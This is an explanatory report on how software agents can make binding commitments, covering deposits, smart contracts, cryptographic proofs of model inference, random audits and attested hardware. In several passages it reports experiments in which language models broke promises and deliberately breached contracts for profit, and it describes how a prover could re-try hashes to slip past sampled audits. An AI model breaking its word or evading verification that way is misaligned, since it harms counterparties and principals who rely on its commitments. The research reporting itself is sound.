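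Deposits also tie up money that could earn a return elsewhere. This hardly matters for a deposit of 2.5, but if defecting on a cooperator paid 50 instead of 5, the deposit would have to exceed 47. If locking up the money costs 5% of the amount, each player would pay more than 2.35 to secure a gain of 2 over mutual defection, and both would be better off without the contract. An agent with twenty partners also needs twenty deposits, while one good reputation can back its promises to all of them.

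The program may also contain a mistake. The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, in the spring of 2016. Its withdrawal routine sent an investor's money before lowering the investor's recorded balance. In June an attacker used a program that, on receiving a payment, called the routine again before the first call had finished. The recorded balance had not yet changed, so the routine paid repeatedly. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, but a built-in waiting period kept the attacker from spending it for several weeks.

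The fund's terms gave the code precedence over any description of it, so the attacker had an argument for keeping the money. Most of Ethereum's users disagreed, and in July they adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's withdrawals still stand. The people who run a blockchain can therefore undo what a smart contract has done, but only if thousands of them agree. Nobody will organise that for two agents arguing over a deposit of 2.5, so a mistake in the code is effectively final for small sums. When a sum is large enough to alarm the whole network, the contract is binding only if the network's users choose not to intervene.

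Finally, block producers can profit from the orders they process. Suppose an agent sends an order to buy 100 tokens at up to $1.10 each when the price is $1.00. The order waits in public view until a producer puts it in a block. The producer can buy first, which pushes the price up, let the agent buy near its limit, and then sell. Sun and colleagues describe trades placed just before another's order (frontrunning) and just after it (backrunning). They treat the producer as a mediator who can simulate everyone else's strategy as often as it likes before choosing its own.

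Sealing the moves hides them until the producer has fixed their order, but a producer can still leave a transaction out. If B bribed producers to hold back the opening of A's sealed move until after the deadline, A could lose its deposit despite having cooperated. Sun and colleagues expect agents to try something similar by flooding the network so that rivals' commitments do not get through. Longer deadlines help because many different producers would have to join in, but they also keep the deposits locked for longer.

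### Agents whose promises nobody enforces

Deposits and self-executing contracts are needed because software agents do not reliably keep their word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in six games that players play only once, in groups of three to five. They told each model what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked for its move. Breaking a promise carried no penalty. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

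The average overstates how often models break their word at others' expense, because Shi and colleagues tested every possible set of announcements, including foolish ones. In one game, a bar is pleasant if fewer than half the players go. If a model has announced that it will stay at home and almost nobody else is going, it can gain $10 by going, without hurting anyone. Models took harmless gains like this 72.9% of the time when they were available, compared with 38.4% when they could gain only at the group's expense. The results are still worrying, because in the games with just two moves, including a Prisoner's Dilemma about splitting a restaurant bill, models broke their word more than 70% of the time when it was profitable.

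A second model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and rated how aware the tested model seemed of breaking its promise. For most models, most of the reasoning showed little awareness. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed the broken promise without mentioning it. The models were also assigned these promises and did not make them themselves. Shi and colleagues think models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

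*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) simulates a situation closer to ordinary business. A customer and a caterer negotiate prices, deliveries and payments in plain English, then take turns paying and delivering for eleven weeks. Ingredient prices vary and some food spoils, but only the caterer sees this. Nothing enforces the contract. The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

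The models reached a deal in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15.1% of the deals left a party worse off than no deal would have. Most of the bad deals came from the environments with the most uncertainty. In one of these, only three of the nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that started with a high demand and gradually lowered it did better. None of the contracts covered supply shortages unless the prompt told the models to address such cases, and the added clauses hardly improved the chance that the parties could carry out the contract.

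To study performance separately, Sajja and colleagues gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and paired them with a program that complied for as long as they did. Depending on the model and its role, the models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol, the worst customer, typically received all the goods and then withheld the last payment, which earned it about 6% more than a customer program that complied. Claude Opus 5 broke 42% of its contracts as a supplier. In one case it delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then deliberately stopped.

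Few of these breaches were due to bad luck. A supplier program that tried to comply failed in only 2.8% of games, and the models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones. When the prompt forbade breaking the contract first, or told the models that they would deal with the same partner again, the breach rate fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models also earned less under these instructions, so a principal who cares only about profit has a reason to leave them out, and the other side usually cannot read the prompt to check for them.

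Nothing guarantees the last payment in Schelling's instalments. A deposit suits this problem well, because a customer that locks up the last payment before the last delivery has nothing left to withhold, and only one instalment is at stake. The caterer's deliveries are harder to secure, because a smart contract would need an oracle to report whether the pizzas arrived.

### Contracts that the game enforces

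In other experiments, agents write contracts that the game's software carries out. This enforcement never fails, no oracle misreports a move, and the agents play for points instead of their principals' money. These experiments can show whether agents are able to draft and use a binding contract, but not how well a blockchain would enforce it.

An early trial, Flashbots' *FRP-38*, gave Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 commitment devices in several classic games. Cooperation improved markedly in simple games but unevenly in complicated ones. In an apple-harvesting game, GPT-4 several times agreed to contracts that restricted picking while it stood among plenty of apples, then picked them anyway and paid the penalty.

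Tewolde and colleagues made a much broader comparison. They had six models play four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in every combination of partners, and told each model to maximise its own points. Without help, the newer models nearly always defected. In the contract version, every player proposed a set of payments that depended on the players' moves. The players voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to accept the winning one.

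On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 without help and 0.80 with contracts. Mediation, in which players can hand their decision to a third party with a published plan, reached 0.70. Playing repeatedly with the same partner gave 0.59. Reputation came last, with 0.32 when players saw a new partner's recent moves and 0.23 when they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. In theory, all these arrangements can support full cooperation. Once the players had accepted a contract, choosing a move took them less reasoning than under any other arrangement, which is probably why contracts did best.

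Scores were uneven across models. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash, run without step-by-step reasoning, scored 1.14, more than it would have scored under full cooperation, while GPT-4o scored 0.45 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues call Claude "overly nice" in some of these games. The contracts therefore raised the total score but also shifted a good deal of it from some models to others.

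In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. In a game where one player invests and the other decides whether to share the return, most models did this in only 50% to 67% of their drafts. Voting compensated for many of these failures, since a group needs only one good proposal. Two agents that each had a draft but no voting procedure would have less protection.

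The deposit calculation assumes that players choose the better move once the contract has made it better, but GPT-4o did not always do so. In some games, it identified one move as best and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". No deposit binds an agent that reasons like this. Competition may remove such agents. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switched to the better-scoring models, cooperation under contracts rose to almost 100%, while cooperation without any arrangement fell further.

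### Code, plain language and false security

In these games each contract was a short list of payments. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a contract's form matters in a more complicated task. Two players cross a small board of red and blue squares, and each must give up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip earns 5.

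Without a contract, players can promise to pay for each other's moves later but may not do so. Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of these promises and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%, in some cases because the promised chips had run out. Under a code contract, the players first negotiate which squares each will pay for. A separate judge model turns the agreement into a structured list, both players approve it, and the software makes the payments automatically. A player who cannot pay when a payment is due loses all its points. Under a plain-language contract, the software keeps the whole conversation instead of a list, and the judge model rereads it at every move to decide whether the agreement covers that move.

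Wyse and colleagues tested six models, each playing against a copy of itself, on 80 boards. Code contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On the boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal 61% of the time with no contract, 79% with a code contract and 46% with a plain-language contract.

Plain-language and code contracts both covered an average of 2.6 squares per game, although the two players needed four chips from each other to finish. They had to arrange the rest during play, and players with plain-language contracts made only half as many such arrangements as players with code contracts. When they turned down a trade, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under code contracts. They seem to have thought the contract had already settled everything. The benefit of code may therefore come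 partly from the short list that both players checked and approved. A plain-language contract with an agreed summary might do much better, but Wyse and colleagues did not test one.

On boards where only one player needed help, code contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. The models often split the squares equally, although the stronger player could have demanded more. When the contracts covered points instead of squares, bargaining became harsher, and on 39% of these boards only one player received any points from the other. All six models date from 2025. Five of them played each board only once, so the differences between individual models are less certain than the overall pattern. A model may also reach agreement more easily with a copy of itself than with a stranger's agent.

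### Locking money in a bank run

In a bank run, the bank needs the money that the agents lock up to stay open. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with fifteen depositors who decide over twelve rounds whether to withdraw. The bank can pay everyone if they wait, but early withdrawals force it to sell assets at a discount, and enough early withdrawals make it fail. In a second simulation, lenders decided whether to renew loans to a borrower, and in a third, backers decided whether to fund a project that needed a minimum sum.

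Fu and colleagues compared three kinds of commitment. In the first, the bank, borrower or project founder paid participants to lock in their money, which they could not then withdraw. In the second, the same party asked for unpaid commitments, which participants could leave after one round's notice. In the third, the participants formed their own coalition, which they could also leave after giving notice. The simulator enforced the locks and certified any totals the agents disclosed. Each of seven models played five episodes under each arrangement, and the table gives the number of successes out of 35.

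| | No commitments | Paid lock-ins | Unpaid commitments on request | Participants' coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank survives** | 8 | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| **Borrower repays all debts** | 6 | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| **Project launches** | 27 | 34 | 30 | 30 |

Paid lock-ins got the most projects launched, but when Fu and colleagues added up everyone's gains and losses, paid lock-ins were not the best arrangement in any of the three settings. In the bank runs, the payments added to the bank's debts and brought it closer to failure, so it made offers sparingly. Paid offers locked in 8.9 units of deposits on average, compared with 11.9 for the coalitions. In crowdfunding, paying backers hardly brought the launch forward, and money sat idle in the meantime.

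Episodes also succeeded more often when agents committed early. When they had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, 82% of episodes succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. Some of this gap may arise because models that commit early would have been less likely to withdraw anyway. But depositors who had not committed were also affected. The chance of withdrawing that they reported stayed near 20% when there was a coalition and rose towards 53% when there were no commitments. One of them gave the certified total as its reason for staying. A smart contract can easily provide such a total, because anyone can read its balance on the ledger.

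The arrangements differed in payment, exit rules and organiser all at once, so the results cannot show which feature mattered most. None of them worked for every model. Claude Sonnet lost all five bank runs without coalitions and survived all five with them, while one of the two GPT models lost all five with or without them.

Unpaid, revocable commitments can work in a bank run because a depositor who expects the others to stay is better off staying too. Each locked deposit reassures the other depositors, who then need no penalty to make them stay. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, learning that A has locked itself into cooperating gives B no reason to cooperate.

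## Proofs that a committed program produced an output

When a smart contract needs the result of a computation, a proof can replace an oracle. In this method, called verifiable computation, A runs a stated program and attaches a proof that anyone can check without trusting A or repeating the run.

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produced and that determine its answers. Let C be a published commitment to the weights, x the prompt and y the reply. In the standard form of the claim, A proves that it knows weights W that match C and give output y on input x. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) adds a random seed r that the server did not choose, because most models pick their words partly at random.

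The word "knows" is necessary because A has to show that it holds a set of weights matching C. A proof that such a set exists would establish little, since other inputs also match C, as with any hash.

### From a program to a proof

**Committing to the weights.** A hashes the weights once and publishes the hash, C. If the weights are public, anyone can download them and recompute C. If they are secret, someone has to vouch that C belongs to the advertised model, because a commitment fixes only the weights, not the name they are sold under, as Lim and Yong (2026) point out in *Seal, Then Sample*. A provider could commit to a "hollow" model, which has a huge number of weights that are mostly zero, and then truthfully prove that its replies came from that model.

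To prove an output, A turns the program's run into equations. Suppose the program multiplies a secret weight w by an input x, squares the result and adds w to get the output y. With w = 3 and x = 5, the steps give 15, 225 and 228. A writes the intermediate values as a and b and has to satisfy three equations: a = w × x, b = a × a and y = b + w. If A claims 229, at least one equation fails, whatever values it chooses for a and b, as long as w is fixed. A language model's computation is also mostly multiplication and addition. For the remaining functions, such as exponentials and square roots, *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables of 65,536 entries, and the prover shows that each input and output pair appears in the table.

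The equations use remainders after division by a prime number, so different numbers can count as equal. With the prime 23, for example, 7 and 30 have the same remainder, and someone could cheat by substituting one for the other. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and sums inside a large model can come close to it. He therefore adds limits on the size of every quantity, so that an equation that holds for the remainders also holds for the numbers themselves.

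**Producing the proof.** For one text of 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words), Solberg's prover commits to more than 600 billion values. To avoid checking them one at a time, A commits to all the values and encodes them in polynomials, arranged so that a certain polynomial is zero everywhere if every equation holds. If any equation fails, that polynomial is not zero everywhere, and if its degree is one million, it has at most one million zeros. A verifier who tests it at a single point, chosen at random from 2^124 possibilities, will miss the error with probability below 1 in 2^103. Real systems rely on the same fact but use many polynomials and several rounds of questions.

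A has to commit before it learns the test point, or it could build a false polynomial that is zero there. To avoid waiting for a verifier to choose the point, A computes it by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so changing any committed value also changes the point.

To check the proof, the verifier recomputes the test points, confirms that the values A reveals there match C and the other commitments, and checks that x and y are the actual prompt and reply. The verifier needs no graphics processor and, when the weights are secret, no access to the model.

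A proof system should have three properties. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the verifier. *Soundness* means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. *Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true, so the provider can keep its weights secret. Solberg's system lacks zero knowledge. He estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, though this does not matter for a model anyone can download.

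These guarantees apply to the protocol as specified, and the software may not match it. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, comes with machine-checked proofs that cover its protocol and a slow reference verifier. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the proofs do not cover the fast verifier meant for daily use, although the two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

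### What a proof costs

The table gives single-machine results from late 2026. FlashProve ran on an Nvidia H100 and Solberg's prover on an RTX PRO 6000. Both models marked "mixture" use only part of their weights for each token. Verification times are for one processor core or thread.

| Prover and model | Parameters | Tokens per proof | Proving time per token | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
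| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick (mixture) | 400 billion | 1,024 | 9 ms | 18.8 MB | 21 s |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture) | 30.5 billion | 4,096 | 21 ms | 106 MiB | 20 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 23 ms | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 16,384 | 24 ms | 346 MiB | 40 s |

The FlashProve figure counts mostly prompt tokens, and by default each proof certifies only the one token that follows the prompt. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference to the speed. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, after which it can serve about 16 million requests. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time.

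Proving a model's output still takes much more computation, and costs much more, than running the model. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times the GPU time that a standard serving program needs to read the same text. Solberg's prover takes 41 to 50 times as long as his own serving program, and about 90 times as long as a faster commercial-style one. He puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, compared with roughly an eighth of a cent for the run itself. Sun and colleagues cited an overhead of 10 to 20 times in 2023, but that figure is now only of historical interest. It applied to networks that ran on ordinary processors and were the size of GPT-2, which has about a thousandth as many weights as today's large models.

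Progress has still been fast. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). That is about 51 seconds per token, compared with 0.009 seconds for FlashProve. Some older estimates are also too high. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeats a calculation that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days. The calculation assumes a separate pass through the model for each token, at the 803 seconds per pass that a 2024 system called zkLLM needed. But once the reply exists, one pass can cover all of it, and Solberg lists the same 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens.

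Modest hardware can prove runs of small programs. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) proved a run of a toy language model with 250,000 weights in 14 seconds on a laptop. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads to prove a run of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, for 16 tokens. An agent that only has to prove it followed a short payment rule would therefore need much less computation than one that has to prove what a large model wrote. Attested hardware provides evidence of which program ran and needs less computation than a proof, but the verifier must trust the chip's maker.

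### Rounding and random choices

Provers work with whole numbers, while ordinary language models use floating-point numbers, which computers round after each step. The result therefore depends on the order of the steps. If a machine keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds back to 100 twice. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. A busy server groups requests differently over time, which changes the order of its additions. The tiny differences that result can change which word the model picks, and therefore the rest of its reply. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and gave 80 distinct replies.

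To avoid this, Solberg and the FlashProve team convert the model into a whole-number version with every rounding step specified. Solberg's version picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions and scores within about two points of it on two standard tests, which he ran on the Qwen3 models. The provider has to serve the whole-number version, because it usually cannot prove a reply generated by the original model. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from the original model matched FlashProve's whole-number version at every token. This is unsurprising, because if the two agree on 93% of tokens and the disagreements are independent, a 100-token reply has less than one chance in a thousand of matching throughout.

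A provider could also generate the reply with a different model, then run the provable version of the committed model and get the same reply. The proof would be valid even though the original reply came from the other model. Usually the customer has no reason to care, since the committed model would have given the same reply.

If a committed program makes random choices, whoever picks the seed can influence its output. Suppose A has committed to a program that cooperates nine times in ten and defects otherwise. If A picks the seed, it can rerun the program in private until it defects, which takes ten tries on average, and then present a valid proof of that run. B should therefore help determine the seed. A first commits to a random number, B sends one of its own, A reveals its number, and both derive the seed from the two numbers. Neither can then control the seed, although A can still refuse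 to reveal its number if it dislikes the outcome.

### Running the model again

A verifier that has the weights can skip the proof and rerun the model. If honest runs on the two machines would match to the last bit, any difference is evidence of cheating. *EigenAI* (2026) settles disputes this way, by checking whether outputs are identical. The method requires control over hardware and software, and it can be slow. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that one library of reproducible operations reduced the speed of a single GPU by 58% to 98%.

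Karvonen and colleagues tolerate small differences instead. A model gives every possible next token a score, and a common way to choose at random is to add noise to each score and take the token with the highest total. The noise depends only on the seed. The verifier runs the finished reply through its own copy of the model, adds the same noise and finds the token it would have chosen at each step. If the provider chose a different one, the verifier records how far that token's total fell below the highest. It averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs. The check needs less compute than the original run because a model reads a finished reply three to five times as fast as it writes one.

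In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. From 300 tokens, the method could detect whether a provider had stored the weights in 4 bits, less precisely than promised, to save money. Its AUC was above 0.999, meaning that a randomly chosen batch from the dishonest provider looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one more than 999 times in 1,000. If the provider also sent compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values, two tokens were enough. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the honest machines differed. On one model, ordinary differences between two kinds of GPU largely hid a slight increase in randomness.

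Fingerprints of the internal values show that the model produces those values when it processes the text, but not that it generated the text, because anyone can write a text and then run the model on it. Only the comparison with a shared seed tests whether the model generated the text.

Even that comparison works better for checking a model provider than for checking an agent's promise. A provider that swaps models leaves evidence across thousands of tokens, but an agent's decision in the Prisoner's Dilemma may be a single word. If "cooperate" and "defect" have nearly the same score, a verifier cannot tell a dishonest switch from a rounding difference. Karvonen and colleagues note that one token rarely gives enough information to decide. For decisions that matter, the parties need exact arithmetic or a program that gives the two options clearly different scores.

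### Random audits and the stake behind them

Checking a few runs at random takes less work than checking all of them, and it can still deter cheating if cheats lose enough when caught. Suppose cheating gains g even if caught, and audits catch it with probability q. A cheat who has staked S expects to gain g − qS, which is negative only if S exceeds g/q. With a gain of 10 and a 5% chance of being caught, the stake must exceed 200. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting on a cooperator gains 2, it must exceed 40 at the same rate.

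The probability q is the chance of being caught, which may be much lower than the chance of being audited. Lim and Yong divide a run of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into 163 chunks. The prover commits to the values passed between chunks, then proves only the first chunk, the last chunk and three chosen at random from the other 161. The proof took 21 minutes on a large server without a GPU, and the verifier needed 46 seconds. If exactly one of those 161 chunks is false, the audit finds it with probability 3/161, or about 1.9%, so deterring a gain of 10 would take a stake of about 537. If the auditor also examined only one run in a hundred, the stake would need to be about 53,700.

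Repeated audits help catch an agent that cheats habitually, but an agent that plans to cheat once faces only one audit. Lim and Yong calculate that 37 independent audits of the same fault have a 50% chance of finding it and that 160 have a 95% chance.

The auditor must also choose the chunks after the prover has committed to the run. A full proof can safely derive its questions from a hash of the prover's own commitments, because a false claim would pass only a negligible fraction of the possible questions. But when only three of 161 chunks are checked, a false run passes under most selections. If the first hash selects the bad chunk, the prover can change something trivial and try again, which took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. They therefore want the commitment recorded first and the chunks chosen by the auditor or a public source of randomness.

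Song avoids the outside source by taking many more samples. If half of the computation is bad, 105 random samples all miss it with probability 1 in 2^105, so a cheat who makes 2^64 attempts still has less than one chance in 2^40. If only a tenth is bad, the verifier needs 691 samples for the same assurance. Song's system checks each sampled piece against the ordinary floating-point run, with a small allowance for rounding, so the provider need not serve a whole-number model. But at the default setting, it guarantees nothing about a provider that gets slightly less than half of the computation wrong. Proving one reply from a very small model took about 100 times as long as generating it, and Song suggests proving at most 1% of replies.

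False alarms raise the stake needed to deter cheating and impose losses on honest agents. Song reports that one re-execution method, SVIP, misses fewer than 5% of cheats and wrongly accuses fewer than 3% of honest providers. Suppose an auditor with exactly those error rates checks 5% of runs. Cheating then raises the chance of losing the stake by 4.6 percentage points, so deterring an agent that would gain 10 by cheating requires a stake of at least 217. With that stake, an honest agent loses an average of about 0.33 per run to false accusations.

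A stake based on the average gain from cheating won't deter an agent that can wait for a rare, very large gain. Suppose cheating usually gains 10, but one time in a thousand it gains 10,000. The average gain is about 20, which suggests a stake of 400 at a 5% audit rate. With that stake, the agent can cheat only when the gain is 10,000, for an expected loss of 20. To deter it, the stake has to exceed 200,000 and stay locked up during ordinary runs too. If there is no limit to the possible gain, no stake is large enough.

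Auditing all large transactions would help if the auditor could recognise them in advance. Even then, the stake has to be larger than the gain from cheating, because the auditor discovers the cheating after the agent has profited from it.

### Making something depend on the proof

A proof concerns a run that has already happened. A can prove that its committed program answered "cooperate" and still defect, because the proof doesn't force A to act on that answer. A can also prove on Monday that it used the promised model, then use a cheaper one on Tuesday and offer no proof. A proof becomes part of a commitment about the future when someone has arranged beforehand for a payment, deposit or access right to be released only if a valid proof arrives.

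Suppose A has a model that reviews legal contracts, B has one that estimates shipping risks, and each needs an answer from the other. Each could save money by sending an answer from a worse model, and the other would not notice in time. Their payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating means sending an answer from the real model. Before exchanging anything, they register commitments to their two models, record the questions, agree on how to derive the seeds, and each deposit 2.5. A gets its deposit back only if, by noon, it delivers an answer with a valid proof that its registered model gave that answer to B's question. Otherwise B gets the money. The same rule applies to B.

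Unlike an oracle, a sound proof system almost never gives a wrong verdict, so a deposit above 2 would be enough if proving were free. If proving costs k points, cooperation brings A only 3 − k, so the deposit has to exceed 2 + k. If a point in the game is worth a dollar, Solberg's 6.4 cents makes k equal to 0.064, and a deposit of 2.5 still works. If a point is worth ten cents, k is 0.64 and the deposit has to exceed 2.64. If a point is worth a cent, the proof costs 6.4 points, more than the 2 points that cooperation gains over mutual defection, so the players are better off without the deal.

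Some procedural details matter more than the cryptography. A and B have to register their models before they know the questions, or A could commit to a model built to give one convenient answer. The proof has to include a fresh number supplied by B, or A could reuse an old proof for a similar question.

Checking the proof on a blockchain would also be impractical for a deposit of 2.5, because every computer on the chain would have to process a 135 MiB file and calculate for 19 seconds. Solberg intends to replace the proof with a smaller one showing that the verifier accepted the original, but he has built only parts of that system. For now, the players could use an escrow holder that runs the verifier on its own machine. They would have to trust it with the money, but anyone with the proof could check its verdict by running the same verifier.

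With a deposit, A can still defect and forfeit the money. Requiring a proof before the action can happen is stronger. Suppose A's principal sets up an account from which the bank will make a payment only if it receives a proof that an approved program ordered it. If defecting requires a payment from that account, no deposit is needed, because the bank refuses any payment that the program did not order, however much A would gain from it. The delay would be nearly two minutes by Solberg's figures, which is acceptable for paying a supplier but too slow for fast trading.

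Access rights could work the same way. A hospital might open its records only to a model that outside evaluators had tested, and require each request to carry a proof that this model made it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods, and Infobae says FlashProve's possible users include regulators who allow only approved models. The proof would identify the model, but knowing a model's weights is not enough to predict how it will behave in a new case.

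Such a gate also depends on who can change it. If A's principal can add a program to the bank's approved list after B inspects it, B learns very little from the inspection. And the gate controls only what passes through it, so a principal with a second account can make the dishonest payment from there, even if the first account is perfectly controlled.

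## Attested hardware and the promise to forget

A proof can show which program A ran, but A's owner can still read everything that passes through the machine, including any secret B has to hand over to get an answer. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor designed to prevent both the operating system and the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs there.

This protection slows a language model only slightly. Schlegel and Sun cite a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, in which it reduced performance by no more than 7%. Solberg's proof, by contrast, cost about fifty times as much as the run itself. Newer chips may behave differently, but the slowdown would have to be several hundred times larger to match the added cost of the proof.

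### How the hardware vouches for a program

Suppose A wants B to send a secret to a program on A's machine. A loads the program into protected memory, which the processor encrypts with a key that stays on the chip. During loading, the processor hashes the program and its starting settings. The resulting hash, called the measurement, would change if even one instruction changed.

In a procedure called remote attestation, the running program generates a pair of keys, keeps the secret key in protected memory and passes the public key to the processor. The processor then signs a short report containing the measurement, the public key and its own firmware version. A chain of certificates links the signature to the chip's manufacturer.

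B follows the certificates back to the manufacturer and rejects the report if the firmware has known flaws. B also compiles the published source code and checks that the compiled program's hash matches the measurement. If it does, B encrypts the secret with the program's public key and sends it. A's owner can see the encrypted message but can't read it, because only the program holds the matching private key.

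The signature is not evidence that the program is harmless. A program that posts every secret on a public website can have a valid attestation, so B, or someone B trusts, has to read the code.

### Accounts that only the program can use

A program can use the same method to hold the key to an account. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma accepts only signed moves, and one attested program has generated both players' keys. Once both players have joined, the program signs "cooperate" for each, and it contains no instruction for signing anything else. Neither player has a key, so neither can sign "defect", and both get 3 without needing a deposit.

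If A can break into the hardware and take its own key, A defects and B gets 0. If the probability that A can do this is f, B expects 3(1 − f) from joining and 1 from mutual defection, so joining is worthwhile if f is below two thirds. This threshold is lenient because B has only 1 point to lose.

Developers from Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots built TEE_HEE, an agent that held its own keys, to post on X every 30 minutes. It went live on 29 October 2024, according to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes how the developers locked themselves out of the agent's accounts. This was simple for the Ethereum account, because the program generated the key and never let it leave the TEE.

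The X account was harder because people already knew its password. The developers gave the program the password to an email account. The program checked that the email account had no recovery options and replaced the password with one it had generated. It then logged in to X through a browser, changed the X password, linked the account to the email address it now controlled, removed every phone number and connected app, and ended every open session. It produced an attestation only after finishing these steps, and included the account's name in it. Anyone who checked the attestation could therefore tell that the program had already taken over the account.

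The developers could still unplug the machine at any time, and after seven days the program revealed its passwords to them. The language model ran outside the TEE, through a service called OpenRouter, so anyone able to alter its replies there could have controlled what the agent posted. X could also have suspended the account.

Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, call agents of this kind self-sovereign. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) is more cautious, and points out that a wallet does not free an agent from an operator who can shut down its servers. TEE_HEE's design achieved something narrower than self-sovereignty. For a week, its developers could not post in its name, and outsiders could check this, but the design did not bind the agent to post anything in particular. The arrangement resembles Schelling's buying agent, except that it lasted only a week.

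### Showing an idea without giving it away

Sealed hardware also lets a software agent make a commitment that no person can make, to learn something and then verifiably forget it. This would solve the disclosure paradox, a problem identified by the economist Kenneth Arrow. A buyer won't pay for an idea before seeing it, but once he has seen it, he no longer needs to pay. The seller expects this and so doesn't reveal the idea.

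*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the risk of disclosing an invention with John Harrison, the clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. Harrison showed officials his chronometer to claim a large reward, and by the paper's account it took him forty years and a king's help to get it. The usual remedy is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), but the inventor still has to discover a breach, prove it and pay for a lawsuit. The paper also cites research on 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many partnerships never formed, possibly because the entrepreneurs feared imitation.

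The proposed alternative is to let two software agents negotiate inside a TEE. The inventor gives her agent the full details of the invention, and the investor gives his agent a budget. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they bargain over the price. The investor's agent then makes an offer or leaves, and the inventor's agent checks the offer. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor together. If either refuses, or time runs out, the program deletes the whole session.

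Suppose an invention would be worth $100,000 with the investor's help and $40,000 if the inventor developed it alone. Without the TEE, she discloses nothing and gets $40,000, while the investor gets nothing. If their agents negotiate inside the TEE, they split the extra $60,000 equally, so the investor pays her $70,000 and gains $30,000. In general, if the inventor could realise a share α of the full value on her own, she gets a share of (1 + α)/2 under the deal.

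A zero-knowledge proof could show that the invention has some useful property without revealing how it works, but Stephenson and colleagues explain that this may not satisfy a buyer. In their example, someone shopping for a forklift accepts a valid proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, and then receives an elephant. The buyer hadn't thought to ask how much water the product drinks. An agent that can examine the invention itself is more likely to notice what it should ask about.

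### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

No TEE is perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues work out how valuable a secret can be before stealing it becomes worthwhile. They divide the secret among several TEE providers so that at least k of them must collude to reconstruct it. The colluders share its value, ω, if nobody catches them, and each pays a penalty C if someone does. If the probability of detection is p_k, collusion does not pay as long as

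(1 − p_k) × ω/k ≤ p_k × C.

Their example has five providers, any three of which could reconstruct the secret. They assume a 0.5% chance of detecting a single breach, rising to 4.4% for a conspiracy of three, because larger conspiracies are harder to hide. They set C at $7.5 billion, one fifth of their estimate of the whole TEE business's value. On these figures, a secret worth up to about $1 billion is safe. An inventor with something more valuable can reveal only part of it, which still leaves her better off than revealing nothing.

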